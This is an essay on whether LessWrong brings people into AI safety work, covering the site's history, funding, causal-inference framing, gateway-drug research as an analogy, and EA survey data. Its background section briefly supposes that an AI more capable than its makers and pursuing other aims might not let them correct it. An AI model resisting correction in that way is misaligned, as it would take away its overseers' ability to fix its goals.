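# Does LessWrong bring people into AI safety work? The evidence and how to test the claim

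## LessWrong and the field it is said to have supplied

LessWrong is an online forum for long essays on reasoning, artificial intelligence and the future of humanity. The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs it today. Many people who now work on preventing an AI catastrophe, or who fund that work, read the site or related writing before they started. The site's supporters conclude that it brought them in, but the sort of person who takes up such work may like such essays anyway.

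### The field

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. People worry that AI poses such a risk because companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the aims its makers intended. A system that pursued other aims and was more capable than its makers might not let them correct it. People could also misuse a system that does obey, for instance to design weapons. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, though people who attend such a summit are likely to be among the most worried.

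AI safety work means paid or sustained effort to prevent that kind of outcome. Technical researchers work out what goes on inside AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, train them to do what their makers want, and build safeguards in case the training fails. Other people draft laws, advise governments or campaign. Others do fieldbuilding, which means finding, teaching and funding the people who do the rest of this work.

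*AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on AI safety in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025. The later figure comes from adding up staff at just over a hundred known organisations, which gives about 600 full-time workers in technical research and 500 in other roles, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. This count leaves out academics who study AI safety outside those organisations and probably includes some staff at broad institutes who work on other things. On balance, the true number is likely to be higher. Even so, the field is small enough that a website could have supplied about a fifth of it by bringing in two hundred people.

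80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruiting and training. It does such recruiting itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Recruiting and training now happen on a large scale, whereas nothing of the kind existed when LessWrong began. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026.

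### From a mailing list to a campus

Yudkowsky wanted to find researchers before LessWrong existed. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to create a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. Around 2001 he also set up a mailing list, SL4, where other members' reasoning exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then did the research himself but made less progress than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the habits of thought he believed AI safety research required. He planned to return to research once a culture existed that would keep producing new researchers.

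The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish their own essays and vote on one another's. Readers call these founding posts the Sequences because he arranged them by theme to be read in order. They cover probability, language, physics, ethics and the ways human judgement goes wrong, and they discuss AI throughout as an example and a concern. MIRI published them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

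Yudkowsky's other big work of these years was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). It appeared free online in instalments from 2010, with the last published on 14 March 2015, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its Harry is raised by a scientist father and investigates magic by experiment. The novel can reach people who would not read an essay on Bayes' theorem, and members of the site knew this. In the 2017 discussion under *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, a plan for rebuilding LessWrong, one participant wanted the novel off the front page because they thought it made the site's ideas too easy to dismiss, but hoped to keep the benefit of "new people finding the community".

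LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the site's own account, attributes this partly to success, because MIRI had gained enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to AI research, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, was working mostly offline. The EA Forum's *LessWrong*, an encyclopedia entry on a related site, is less flattering and says Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction. Both say that good writers left for their own blogs, the best known being Scott Alexander, who started Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been, and some people declared the site dead, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

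By then, though, the community extended well beyond one website. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes a social and intellectual community with LessWrong at its centre and Yudkowsky and Alexander as its main influences. Someone who discovered Slate Star Codex in 2015, went to a local meetup and never opened LessWrong was still reading writers who had become known through LessWrong. Anyone counting the people the site "brought in" has to decide whether to include that reader.

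The revival began in 2016, when Anna Salamon complained in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* that there was no longer one place where a good argument would reliably be read and answered, and where others would object if a writer later ignored it. The next year Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace became LessWrong's first full-time staff and began building a new version of the site. Matthew Graves gave "part-time support and oversight from MIRI", according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. They relaunched the site on new code in late 2017. Explaining the motive in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), Habryka wrote that the community had great potential to affect the long-term future and that a failing website was holding back its health and growth.

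In 2018 the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Habryka (2024) writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand the subject from public writing, if that was possible at all, because a few researchers shared much of the knowledge in conversation. He estimates that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts gave many people a workable introduction. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in 2020 that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Helping people learn the subject is different from persuading them that AI is dangerous. Someone who was already worried and had no link to the rationalist community could still have needed those posts to start.

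The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021 and widened its work. It bought a hotel in downtown Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million on renovation, and now runs it as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and residential programmes. In 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the site drew about 5 million visitors.

Lightcone counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025. That is about 60,000 views a day, or four times the old peak. Very few of those users read much. For 2024, Habryka reported about 3 million users and 12 million minutes of reading, an average of about four minutes per person for the year. He put the number of active users between 3,000 and 30,000. If the site does change people's careers, it presumably does so among these active users, so the total number of users is of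 little use for judging its effect.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. It developed at the same time as LessWrong and drew on many of the same people. Its causes include global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, and it has its own forum, conferences, student groups and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours. Habryka ran the first EA Global, the movement's main conference.

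The EA Forum post *Read the Sequences* describes the EA and LessWrong communities as heavily overlapping but distinct, with some friction between them. Newer members of EA, who often arrive through a university group, sometimes dismiss the LessWrong canon as weird or unimportant. The post responds that many people who do very valuable work in EA first became interested through the Sequences or HPMOR.

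That overlap makes credit hard to assign. Someone might read HPMOR at fifteen, join an EA group at university, talk to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and then get a place on a research fellowship. That person could count as a success for all four, and each might deserve part of the credit, but any three might also have been enough.

### The claim, and what hangs on it

In the essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky described a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site: many causes benefit when more people reason well, because seeing their case takes a little more rationality than usual. His own institute was the extreme example. After years of bogging down, he wrote, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he stopped recruiting for the project directly and tried to produce the kind of people who might join it. He expected some of them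 to go to other causes and thought that was fine. By 2011 he reported that the institute had grown faster, and attracted more interesting people, since he began explaining the basics. This is a simple before-and-after comparison by the person who did the explaining, and interest in the subject was growing on the internet generally during those years.

Habryka makes the present-day version of the claim. He writes that the most popular LessWrong posts, Slate Star Codex posts and books like HPMOR are "usually people's first exposure" to the community's core ideas and to concern about existential risk from AI. People who have thought about these things for years then write on the site, and their writing attracts new readers. Habryka calls this the central growth loop of the rationalist world. A newcomer who becomes an active contributor usually takes three or four years to do so, and spends a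 lot of that time in person with others. Habryka was asking readers for $3 million when he wrote this. He also doesn't specify which "people" he means, and the claim about first exposure may well be true of regulars at Lighthaven but false of the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours, writing for a wider audience in 2026, lists other works that are often someone's first introduction to AI safety, including a video series, its own podcast and *AI 2027*.

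Knowing where people first heard of an idea also doesn't show what moved them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom Habryka quotes, makes a bolder claim about an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death With Dignity" for MIRI. Based on occasional conversations with newcomers, Wentworth would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment research over the following year did so mainly because of that post. A handful of conversations is weak evidence for a causal claim, and ChatGPT, which came out during the same year, could also have drawn people in.

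A sceptic would reply that people who are happy to read hundreds of pages about probability and thinking machines are already the kind who end up worrying about AI and wanting to work on it. They would have joined the field anyway, through a book, a course or the news, and merely happened to come across LessWrong on the way.

Funders have had to take a side on this question, at least implicitly. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), has asked people in the field what influenced them and used their answers to estimate what each project achieved per dollar. According to Habryka, its 2020 figures put the cost per unit of impact at $46 for LessWrong and $88 for 80,000 Hours. If the sceptic is right, some of the impact credited to that spending would have happened without it.

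LessWrong and Lightcone have lost major funders despite favorable estimates of their impact. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given them more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. The Future Fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, which Habryka attributes largely to reputation rather than doubts about results. Lightcone now depends mostly on private donors, who have to judge the claim for themselves. It needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

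An estimate that 80,000 Hours made for a different project shows how much such a judgement can affect the result. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The same alumni would amount to about ten careers if the figure were 1%, or about 500 if it were 50%. A donor choosing between a course and a forum needs that percentage for both.

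## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

"LessWrong brings people into AI safety work" is a claim about how many people would have ended up elsewhere without LessWrong. 80,000 Hours had to guess the same kind of number for BlueDot's courses. Hardly any finding could count against the claim as worded, because a supporter can count fans of Scott Alexander as readers and worried students as recruits without saying what either would otherwise have done. Testing it requires deciding what counts as exposure to LessWrong, what counts as entering the field, which people the claim covers and what to compare them with.

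### Four choices

Exposure could mean reading the site itself, reading anything by Yudkowsky wherever he published it, reading HPMOR or Alexander's blog, or going to a meetup. The definition also needs a minimum amount of exposure, since most users read very little. How broadly we define exposure can change the answer. A teenager might have come across HPMOR, the blog and the site, any one of which would have been enough to start her towards AI safety research. Taking away one of them would then make no difference to her, but taking away all three might.

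Phillips (2015), in *Gateway Effects*, calls such an outcome overdetermined. He was writing about whether e-cigarettes lead people to smoke, and he worked for a consumer group that advocates smoke-free alternatives to cigarettes, so he wasn't neutral, but his logic doesn't depend on his position. Suppose a woman inclined to smoke gets her first cigarette from a friend. If she had been home sick that day, she might well have asked a different friend for a puff a month later. For LessWrong, this means that a broad definition of exposure will tend to give a larger effect, but one that is less useful for deciding whether to fund the website.

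Arrival could mean coming to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, taking a step such as applying for a fellowship, getting a job, or donating. One person can change a lot on one of these measures and little on another. *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong* describes how its author's gut feeling about how soon advanced AI might come caught up with their reasoned opinion after Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022. Two days later the author asked a member of the LessWrong team about its interview process, and on 5 July they started work at Lightcone. "Death With Dignity" seems to have changed the author's beliefs rather little but may have changed their career a lot, although they might have made the same move a year later.

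The claim also needs to specify whom it covers. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that an average effect in one population need not hold in another. LessWrong could easily have mattered more to a student in 2010 than it does to one in 2026, who can choose among courses and fellowships. The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured against the field or against the site's readers. If LessWrong had brought in a fifth of today's AI safety workers, they would be a large share of the field, but only about one person for every 15,000 users the site had in 2024.

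The last choice is what to compare LessWrong with. In Höfler's example, the effect a drug trial measures depends on whether the new drug is compared with a placebo or with an existing drug. Likewise, LessWrong could bring more people into AI safety work than having no forum would, but no more than whatever forum would have developed in its place.

LessWrong's effect also depends on how we imagine removing the site. Höfler borrows the case of a heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54 and asks how long he would have lived without the cancer. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, and he might have lived much longer than if chemotherapy had cured the cancer but left his other risks unchanged. Similarly, a student who never saw LessWrong could still take courses and read papers by people who had, but some of those courses and papers might not exist if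 Yudkowsky had never founded the site. A historian of the field wants to know what would have happened without the site, while a donor wants to know what would happen if it closed next year.

### One person, two outcomes

With those choices made, we can define the effect exactly. Take one student and one date. Let Y₁ be 1 if she is doing AI safety work by that date after finding the site, and 0 if she isn't. Let Y₀ be the same thing for the life in which she never finds it. The effect of the site on her is

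Y₁ − Y₀.

The site's effect on a person is 1 if it brought her into AI safety work, 0 if she would have entered either way or stayed out either way, and −1 if it put her off. We can't observe this effect directly, because we see only what she did with the site or what she did without it, never both. The outcome we don't see is called the counterfactual. Phillips describes the ideal experiment as running the history of the world twice and following each person through both versions. Since that is impossible, researchers estimate average effects over groups. These averages can hide individual effects, since a site that brought in 50 people and drove away 50 others would show an average effect of zero.

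The obvious way to estimate the average is to compare readers with non-readers. Höfler gives the condition under which this works: the non-readers must behave as the readers would have behaved if they hadn't read. Otherwise the comparison adds two things together:

gap between readers and non-readers = effect of the site on its readers + gap that would have existed anyway.

The second part comes from confounders, which are traits that make a person more likely both to find LessWrong and to enter the field, such as an early interest in AI. We can't work out the size of each part from the total alone.

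The simple version of this method also assumes that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else. Höfler points out that this fails for influenza, where vaccinating some people protects others. It probably fails here as well. If a LessWrong reader starts a training programme and the programme recruits someone who has never opened the site, a comparison of readers with non-readers counts that recruit among the non-readers and so understates the site's effect.

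### Four explanations

If AI safety workers turn out to be much more likely than other people to have read LessWrong, at least four things could explain it.

LessWrong may have a gateway effect, causing some people to enter AI safety work who would otherwise never have done so. There may be a selection effect, where people who were already likely to enter are also more likely to read the site, so reading and entry are correlated without one causing the other. The site may accelerate entry, so that people who would have entered anyway do so sooner. Or it may be a meeting place, where people arrive already convinced and look for colleagues, so their interest in AI safety leads them to read the site. Phillips thinks this kind of reverse causation explains much of the link between e-cigarettes and smoking, since people mostly take up e-cigarettes because they already smoke and want to stop.

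| Explanation | The same person without the site | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Never enters | Readers enter more often than non-readers who were equally interested beforehand, and the gap lasts |
| Selection | Enters at the same time | The gap disappears among people who were equally interested beforehand |
| Acceleration | Enters later | Readers lead at first, and equally interested non-readers catch up |
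| Meeting place | Enters anyway, perhaps with different colleagues | People commit to the work before they start using the site |

All four can be true at once of different people, so the sensible question is how many people each one accounts for.

Whether a study can tell a gateway effect from acceleration depends on how long it follows people. If the site brings someone into the field eight years early, a five-year study will record a gateway effect. Phillips calls something a gateway effect only if the outcome "would have never occurred otherwise". According to Höfler, courts also accept as a cause something that made the event happen earlier. I suspect acceleration is worth measuring in AI safety too, though separately, because someone who started in 2015 instead of 2022 added seven years of work, some of it while the field was still tiny.

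A meeting place can also be a gateway. Someone who is already convinced that AI safety matters but knows nobody in the field may give up and take a job elsewhere. If LessWrong introduces her to the people who later hire her, it has changed her career without changing her beliefs. This is another reason to define "arrival" before looking at any data.

Finding that many AI safety workers read the site does little to separate these explanations, because all of them predict it. Phillips illustrates the problem with a hypothetical believer who gives a 50% chance to e-cigarettes causing smoking, 1% each to reverse causation and confounding, and 48% to there being no association. Under any of the first three, a study would have an 80% chance of finding an association, against 5% under the last. After a study finds one, the believer's confidence in causation rises from 50% to 91%, but the two rivals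 rise in the same proportion, from 1% to about 2% each. The study is evidence only against there being no association, and the believer already favored causation over the two rivals before seeing it.

### A site that changes nothing

An invented example shows how large an association selection alone can produce when LessWrong has no effect on anyone. Of 100,000 students, 2,000 already have a strong interest in AI safety. Half of these 2,000 find LessWrong, and 10% enter AI safety work, at the same rate whether or not they find the site. Of the other 98,000, 1% find LessWrong and 0.05% enter AI safety work, again at the same rate either way.

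| Students | Found the site | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior interest | 1,000, of whom 100 enter | 1,000, of whom 100 enter |
| Everyone else | 980, of whom about 0.5 enter | 97,020, of whom about 48.5 enter |
| Total | 1,980, of whom 5.1% enter | 98,020, of whom 0.15% enter |

Readers are 2% of the students and 40% of the entrants, so they enter the field at about 33 times the rate of non-readers. A survey of this field would find many LessWrong readers, many of whom could truthfully say they had read the site before they started.

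Now suppose the totals are the same, but readers and non-readers start out equally interested and the site causes the whole difference in their entry rates. Without the site, readers would enter at 0.15% like everybody else, so three of them would enter. The site would then be responsible for about 97 of the 100 readers who entered. A ratio of 33 is therefore compatible with LessWrong having recruited nobody and with it having recruited nearly every reader in the field.

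The difference between the two worlds is prior interest. In the invented example, the association vanishes when we compare keen students only with other keen students, but that requires an accurate measure of who was keen, and a fairly good one doesn't help much. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 80% of the keen students and labels the other 400 as not keen. Among all the students labelled not keen, 1.7% of readers enter and 0.07% of non-readers do, a ratio of about 25. A researcher could therefore adjust for prior interest and report that most of the association survived, even though the site does nothing. The same problem will affect calculations on real survey data. Randomised tests avoid it because chance decides who reads.

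### The precedent of gateway drugs

Drug researchers have argued over a similar claim for half a century. In the 1930s some people held that marijuana inevitably leads to heroin addiction, and testimony to the US Congress in the 1950s relied on the idea. The modern version dates from 1975, when Denise Kandel reported on two surveys that followed high school students in New York State. *The Gateway Theory of Drug Use* (Oxford University Press) recounts that readers disagreed about what her paper claimed, partly because some of its sentences described the stages of drug use as necessary and others only as likely.

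In 2002 Kandel and Richard Jessor split the gateway hypothesis into three propositions. The first is that young people usually take up drugs in a certain order, with alcohol and cigarettes before marijuana and marijuana before cocaine or heroin. The second is that those who use a drug at one stage are more likely to use one from the next. The third is that using the earlier drug causes them to move on. Kandel and Jessor concluded that the third lacked scientific support. Much of what people say in favour of LessWrong matches only the first two propositions. They say that someone read the site before entering AI safety work, or that readers are more likely to enter it, but neither shows that reading the site caused anyone to enter.

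That same year Andrew Morral, Daniel McCaffrey and Susan Paddock, of the research institute RAND, tested whether the pattern could arise without a gateway effect. RAND's *Using Marijuana May Not Raise the Risk of Using Harder Drugs* (2003) lists the three facts they set out to explain. Marijuana users are many times more likely than non-users to go on to use hard drugs, almost everyone who has used both used marijuana first, and heavier marijuana users are more likely to progress to hard drugs.

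The team took the drug histories of more than 58,000 Americans aged 12 to 25 from surveys between 1982 and 1994, and built a statistical model in which marijuana had no influence on later drug use. Whether a simulated youth started using a drug depended only on the age at which they first had the chance to try it, their general propensity to use drugs, and luck. The researchers assumed that propensity follows a bell curve.

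The model reproduced all three facts, two of them more strongly than in the real data. Its marijuana users were at greater risk of moving to hard drugs than real users, and 1.1% of its adolescents tried hard drugs before marijuana, compared with 1.6% in the surveys. RAND concluded that the result doesn't disprove the gateway theory and shows only that another explanation fits the same data. The propensity in the model corresponds to prior interest in the student example, and the model gets the order of events right because young people get the chance to try marijuana earlier. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old can read LessWrong for free, but almost nobody can get a job in AI safety at that age, so most people who do both will have read LessWrong first, whether or not it influenced them.

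Comparing twins holds propensity roughly constant. In *Escalation of Drug Use in Early-Onset Cannabis Users vs Co-twin Controls*, Lynskey, Heath and colleagues (2003) compared 311 same-sex pairs of Australian twins in which one twin had used cannabis before 17 and the other hadn't. The early users' odds of other drug use, alcohol dependence and drug problems were 2.1 to 5.2 times their twins' odds. Adjusting for known risks such as conduct disorder, depression and early drinking made almost no difference. The team hadn't expected this, according to its later paper, *An Australian twin study of cannabis and other illicit drug use*. The result also didn't differ significantly between identical twins, who share all their genes, and fraternal twins, who share about half. Inherited propensity and family background therefore couldn't fully explain the result.

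Five years later another twin study pointed the other way. Cleveland and Wiebe (2008), in *Understanding the association between adolescent marijuana use and later serious drug use*, used American twins and adjusted for earlier hard drug use and for friends' marijuana use. Among fraternal pairs, the twin who had used more marijuana went on to use more hard drugs. Among identical pairs the difference in marijuana use predicted nothing, which is what one would expect if genes drive both. That reading isn't forced, however. Identical twins tend to differ little, so mistakes in what they report make up more of the recorded difference between them, and such mistakes can hide a real effect. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) took up this problem in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*

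*Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects* (Zellers, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared the twins in 240 pairs where one lived in a US state with legal recreational cannabis and the other in a state without it. The twins in the legal states used cannabis more often, by 0.11 standard deviations, and the study detected no increase in their use of other illicit drugs. This is a weak test of the gateway hypothesis, because the participants were between 24 and 49, past the age at which most people start using drugs, and such a small rise in cannabis use could hardly have had a detectable effect on other drug use.

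None of these designs explains why one twin started using cannabis and the other didn't. If one of them made new friends, those friends could account for both the cannabis and the cocaine. Lynskey and colleagues thought that the social setting in which people get cannabis might matter, because it makes other drugs seem less forbidden and easier to buy. That would still be a kind of gateway, but the cause would be the company people keep rather than the drug. The same question applies to LessWrong, since a reader may have changed careers because of an argument in an essay or because of someone they met at a party in Berkeley.

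The dispute remains open. A 2018 report for the US Department of Justice, quoted in *Questioning assumptions about the abuse potential of medical cannabis and cannabinoids*, found the research mixed and concluded that nobody could yet claim a causal link. More recently, *Genetic influences and causal pathways shared between cannabis use disorder* used gene variants associated with cannabis use as a rough substitute for random assignment, and inferred that cannabis use does raise the risk of opioid addiction. This method assumes that the variants affect opioid use only through cannabis, which would be false if a variant increased the appetite for drugs in general.

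The analogy is too hard on LessWrong in one respect. Phillips finds a tobacco gateway implausible from the start because it requires someone to prefer abstaining to smoking, find a safer product she likes better than either, and then switch to smoking, her last choice. A LessWrong gateway requires nothing so odd, since people do change their plans after reading a persuasive argument, and many of the site's essays were written to persuade. A gateway effect of some size is therefore quite believable before we look at any data. The drug research gives no reason to doubt this, but it does show that the usual evidence would look much the same if there were no gateway effect.

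### A version that could fail

Phillips also complains that believers in the tobacco gateway never say how big the effect is. If they mean only that e-cigarettes have led at least one person to smoke, no statistics could refute them. The effect would be easy to see if it applied to half of all users who would otherwise never have smoked. He suggests testing a figure of around 5%, which is large enough to matter and small enough to be plausible.

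A comparable claim for LessWrong might be that, of the people who read at least 20 hours of the site between 2009 and 2015 and began full-time AI safety work within ten years, at least a fifth would not have begun in that time if they had never come across the site. The numbers are arbitrary, and a supporter may prefer others, but each of the four choices is explicit and the claim could turn out to be false. The claim would be doubtful if people who were just as interested in AI beforehand, but never found the site, entered the field at nearly the same rate.

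Testing even this claim would require a large study. If the site accounted for a fifth of the 100 entries among the student example's 1,000 keen readers, 10% of keen readers would enter the field, compared with 8% of keen non-readers. A study would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With 1,000 in each group, it could reliably detect an effect only if the site accounted for about a third or more of its keen readers' entries.

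## Counting where people first met the ideas

An easier way to start is to ask people already involved where they first came across the ideas. Their answers don't show what they would have done without that source. But if almost nobody names a source, it probably didn't start many careers, though it may have helped people later. Most of the numbers come from surveys of effective altruists, a wider group than AI safety workers.

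### LessWrong's shrinking share

The longest series is the EA Survey, which volunteers began in 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the answers of 813 people who said yes to "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" When asked where they had first heard about EA, 255 of them (31%) named LessWrong, the most common answer. A friend was named by 119, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, by 82, and 80,000 Hours by 41. Later analysts of the series give LessWrong 39.1% for 2014, which is the figure you get by leaving out blank answers and "Other".

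Five years later, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that only 9.6% of the 2,137 people who answered the question "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" chose LessWrong. By 2024, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were well ahead of LessWrong.

| EA Survey | LessWrong | Friend or other personal contact | 80,000 Hours | Scott Alexander's blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31.4% | 14.6% | 5.0% | no separate option |
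| 2018 | 12% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 14% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 2024 | under 10% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 8.4% |

The last column explains some of the fall. In 2014, someone who had found EA through Alexander's blog, then called Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten, had to choose LessWrong, "Other", or whatever else seemed closest. By 2019 the blog had its own option. Together, LessWrong and the blog come to 16.4% in 2019, more than personal contacts. If both are counted, the rationalist share fell from roughly a third to a sixth, rather than to a tenth. Which figure to use depends on what counts as exposure.

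HPMOR also falls into more than one category. Of the 58 people who ticked LessWrong in 2019 and added details, 24% mentioned the novel, but other people who found EA through it ticked "book". Of the 75 people who ticked "I don't remember" but added details, 18% mentioned LessWrong. Others weren't sure whether it was LessWrong or 80,000 Hours.

The organisers also ask people to tick everything that was important in getting them involved. In 2014, 44.1% ticked LessWrong. The figure dropped to about 20% by 2017 and has stayed near that level since. In 2024, at least twice as many people called LessWrong important as had first heard of EA there. The extra people presumably came across the site after hearing about EA somewhere else, so a count of first contacts misses them.

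### Who gets the link

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the survey's organisers can't draw a random sample. They post a link wherever they expect to find people. One critic of the 2014 survey compared this to studying Oxford's Christians by asking the local clergy to spread the word. If the Catholic priest announces the survey in his sermon and the evangelical pastor declines to mention it, the results will make Oxford's Christians look overwhelmingly Catholic.

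In 2014, users could find the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or GiveWell, which recommends charities. LessWrong sent more respondents than any other place, 288 of the 813 according to the breakdowns by referral group from Hurford and colleagues. They warned that this could have made the site look more important as a recruiter than it was.

The 2024 survey shows how much such a link can affect the results. About 14.6% of respondents had come to the survey from Astral Codex Ten. In the survey's analysis, excluding them lowered the share who had first heard of EA through the blog from 8.4% to 4.6%. This implies that about 31% of the people who followed the blog's link had first heard of EA through the blog, compared with 4.6% of everyone else. Excluding people who came from 80,000 Hours similarly lowered that source's share from 15.8% to 11.5%.

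People who found EA through Alexander's blog are likely to still read it, so excluding everyone who followed his link to the survey removes real recruits along with any surplus of his readers. The 4.6% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the corrected one. Correcting for the surplus would require knowing what fraction of all effective altruists read the blog, which a survey that relies on posted links can't measure.

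LessWrong's decline may partly reflect who took the survey rather than who had joined the movement. The organisers kept announcing the survey on the site. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts there, includes announcements of the EA Surveys of 2014, 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020. But the 2014 announcement drew 148 comments and the 2019 one drew five. Far fewer LessWrong readers probably noticed the later posts, given how quiet the site had become, but it's hard to say how much of the decline this explains.

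Counts can help here, because advertising can distort a share in either direction but can't create recruits who don't exist. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. If so, the 255 people who named LessWrong were at least 13% of the movement, and perhaps 26%, even if the survey had reached everyone who came in that way. This minimum depends on Todd's estimate, and he may have defined effective altruists more strictly than "however loosely". With that caveat, LessWrong seems to have introduced a substantial part of the early movement to EA.

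### A smaller share of a bigger movement

A source's share can fall because it recruits fewer people or because other sources recruit more. Suppose a movement gains 100 newcomers in one year, 40 of them through a website. Five years later it gains 500 newcomers, again with 40 through the website. The site's share has dropped from 40% to 8%, but it brings in as many people as before. A donor who wants to know what the site achieves should look at the number of people it brings in.

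Something like this may have happened to LessWrong. Its share fell by more than two-thirds between 2014 and 2019, to 9.6%, but the number of people fell by only about a fifth, from 255 to about 205.

Those counts include everyone in the movement at the time, however long ago they joined. Someone who found EA through LessWrong in 2012 and stayed could appear in both surveys. The site could have recruited almost nobody after 2014 and still accounted for 200 people in the 2019 survey. We need the number of newcomers each year instead.

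Rethink Priorities split the answers by when people joined. LessWrong's share was lower among later arrivals, while 80,000 Hours accounted for 17% of newcomers in both 2018 and 2019. This makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to longtime members. But the split still compares shares rather than numbers of people, and it omits people who joined in 2012 and had left by 2019. If people who came through LessWrong were more or less likely than others to leave, the split would be a misleading guide to how many people the site originally brought in.

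Raw counts are also hard to compare across surveys, because they rise and fall with the organisers' efforts to find respondents. Just over 2,000 people took the EA Survey in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. The comparison can still be useful. In a comment on Sleegers and Moss, *EA Survey 2022*, a reader asked whether LessWrong, GiveWell and Giving What We Can were getting worse at recruiting or just faced more competition. A member of the survey team replied that about as many people named GiveWell as in earlier years, though its share had fallen, while Giving What We Can had fallen in both number and share. So GiveWell seems to have been recruiting steadily inside a growing movement. The same check would be easy to run for LessWrong.

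Money also went into the competing routes. Another commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on growing the part of EA concerned with the long-run future, including $2.6 million for marketing by 80,000 Hours in 2022. Advertising on that scale would shrink a website's share of first encounters even if the website itself did not change.

### Finding the ideas twice

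In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a group much closer to the AI safety field. Its advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017 and who were doing, or might do, work to improve the long-run future, which includes work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked them for their "origin story" and how they first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas." "Adjacent" mostly meant rationality and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on existential risk.

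An analyst read the answers of 217 people and sorted them by source. Personal contact was the most common. LessWrong and HPMOR had somewhat larger shares than in that year's EA Survey. This would be consistent with LessWrong mattering more for AI risk than for charity, but the difference in wording could also explain it.

Respondents first met the ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% were 18 or under. The median year was 2015, so about half had their first contact when someone curious about AI risk had far fewer places to go than today. This delay affects how common each source appears. Podcasts introduced only about 2% of this group but around 7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, which included more newcomers. Similarly, a survey of experienced AI safety workers in 2026 would show much more about how people arrived around 2020 than about how they arrive now.

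Another person was involved in 79 of the 217 first contacts (36%), but the analyst gave a friend the main credit in only about a quarter of cases. If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing, and the respondent loved it and ended up on LessWrong, the analyst credited HPMOR, because anyone could have played the friend's part, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR". Sorting the answers this way meant guessing what would have happened otherwise, and the guess could be wrong. Perhaps nobody else would have mentioned the novel, or the same friend would have recommended another book that worked just as well. The analyst conceded that the distinction might be a bad idea.

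Thirteen people (6%) described finding two clusters of these ideas separately and only later learning that they were connected. For instance, someone might have found LessWrong one year and GiveWell the next, without following a link from one to the other. The analyst thought the true number was much higher, because the survey didn't ask about it.

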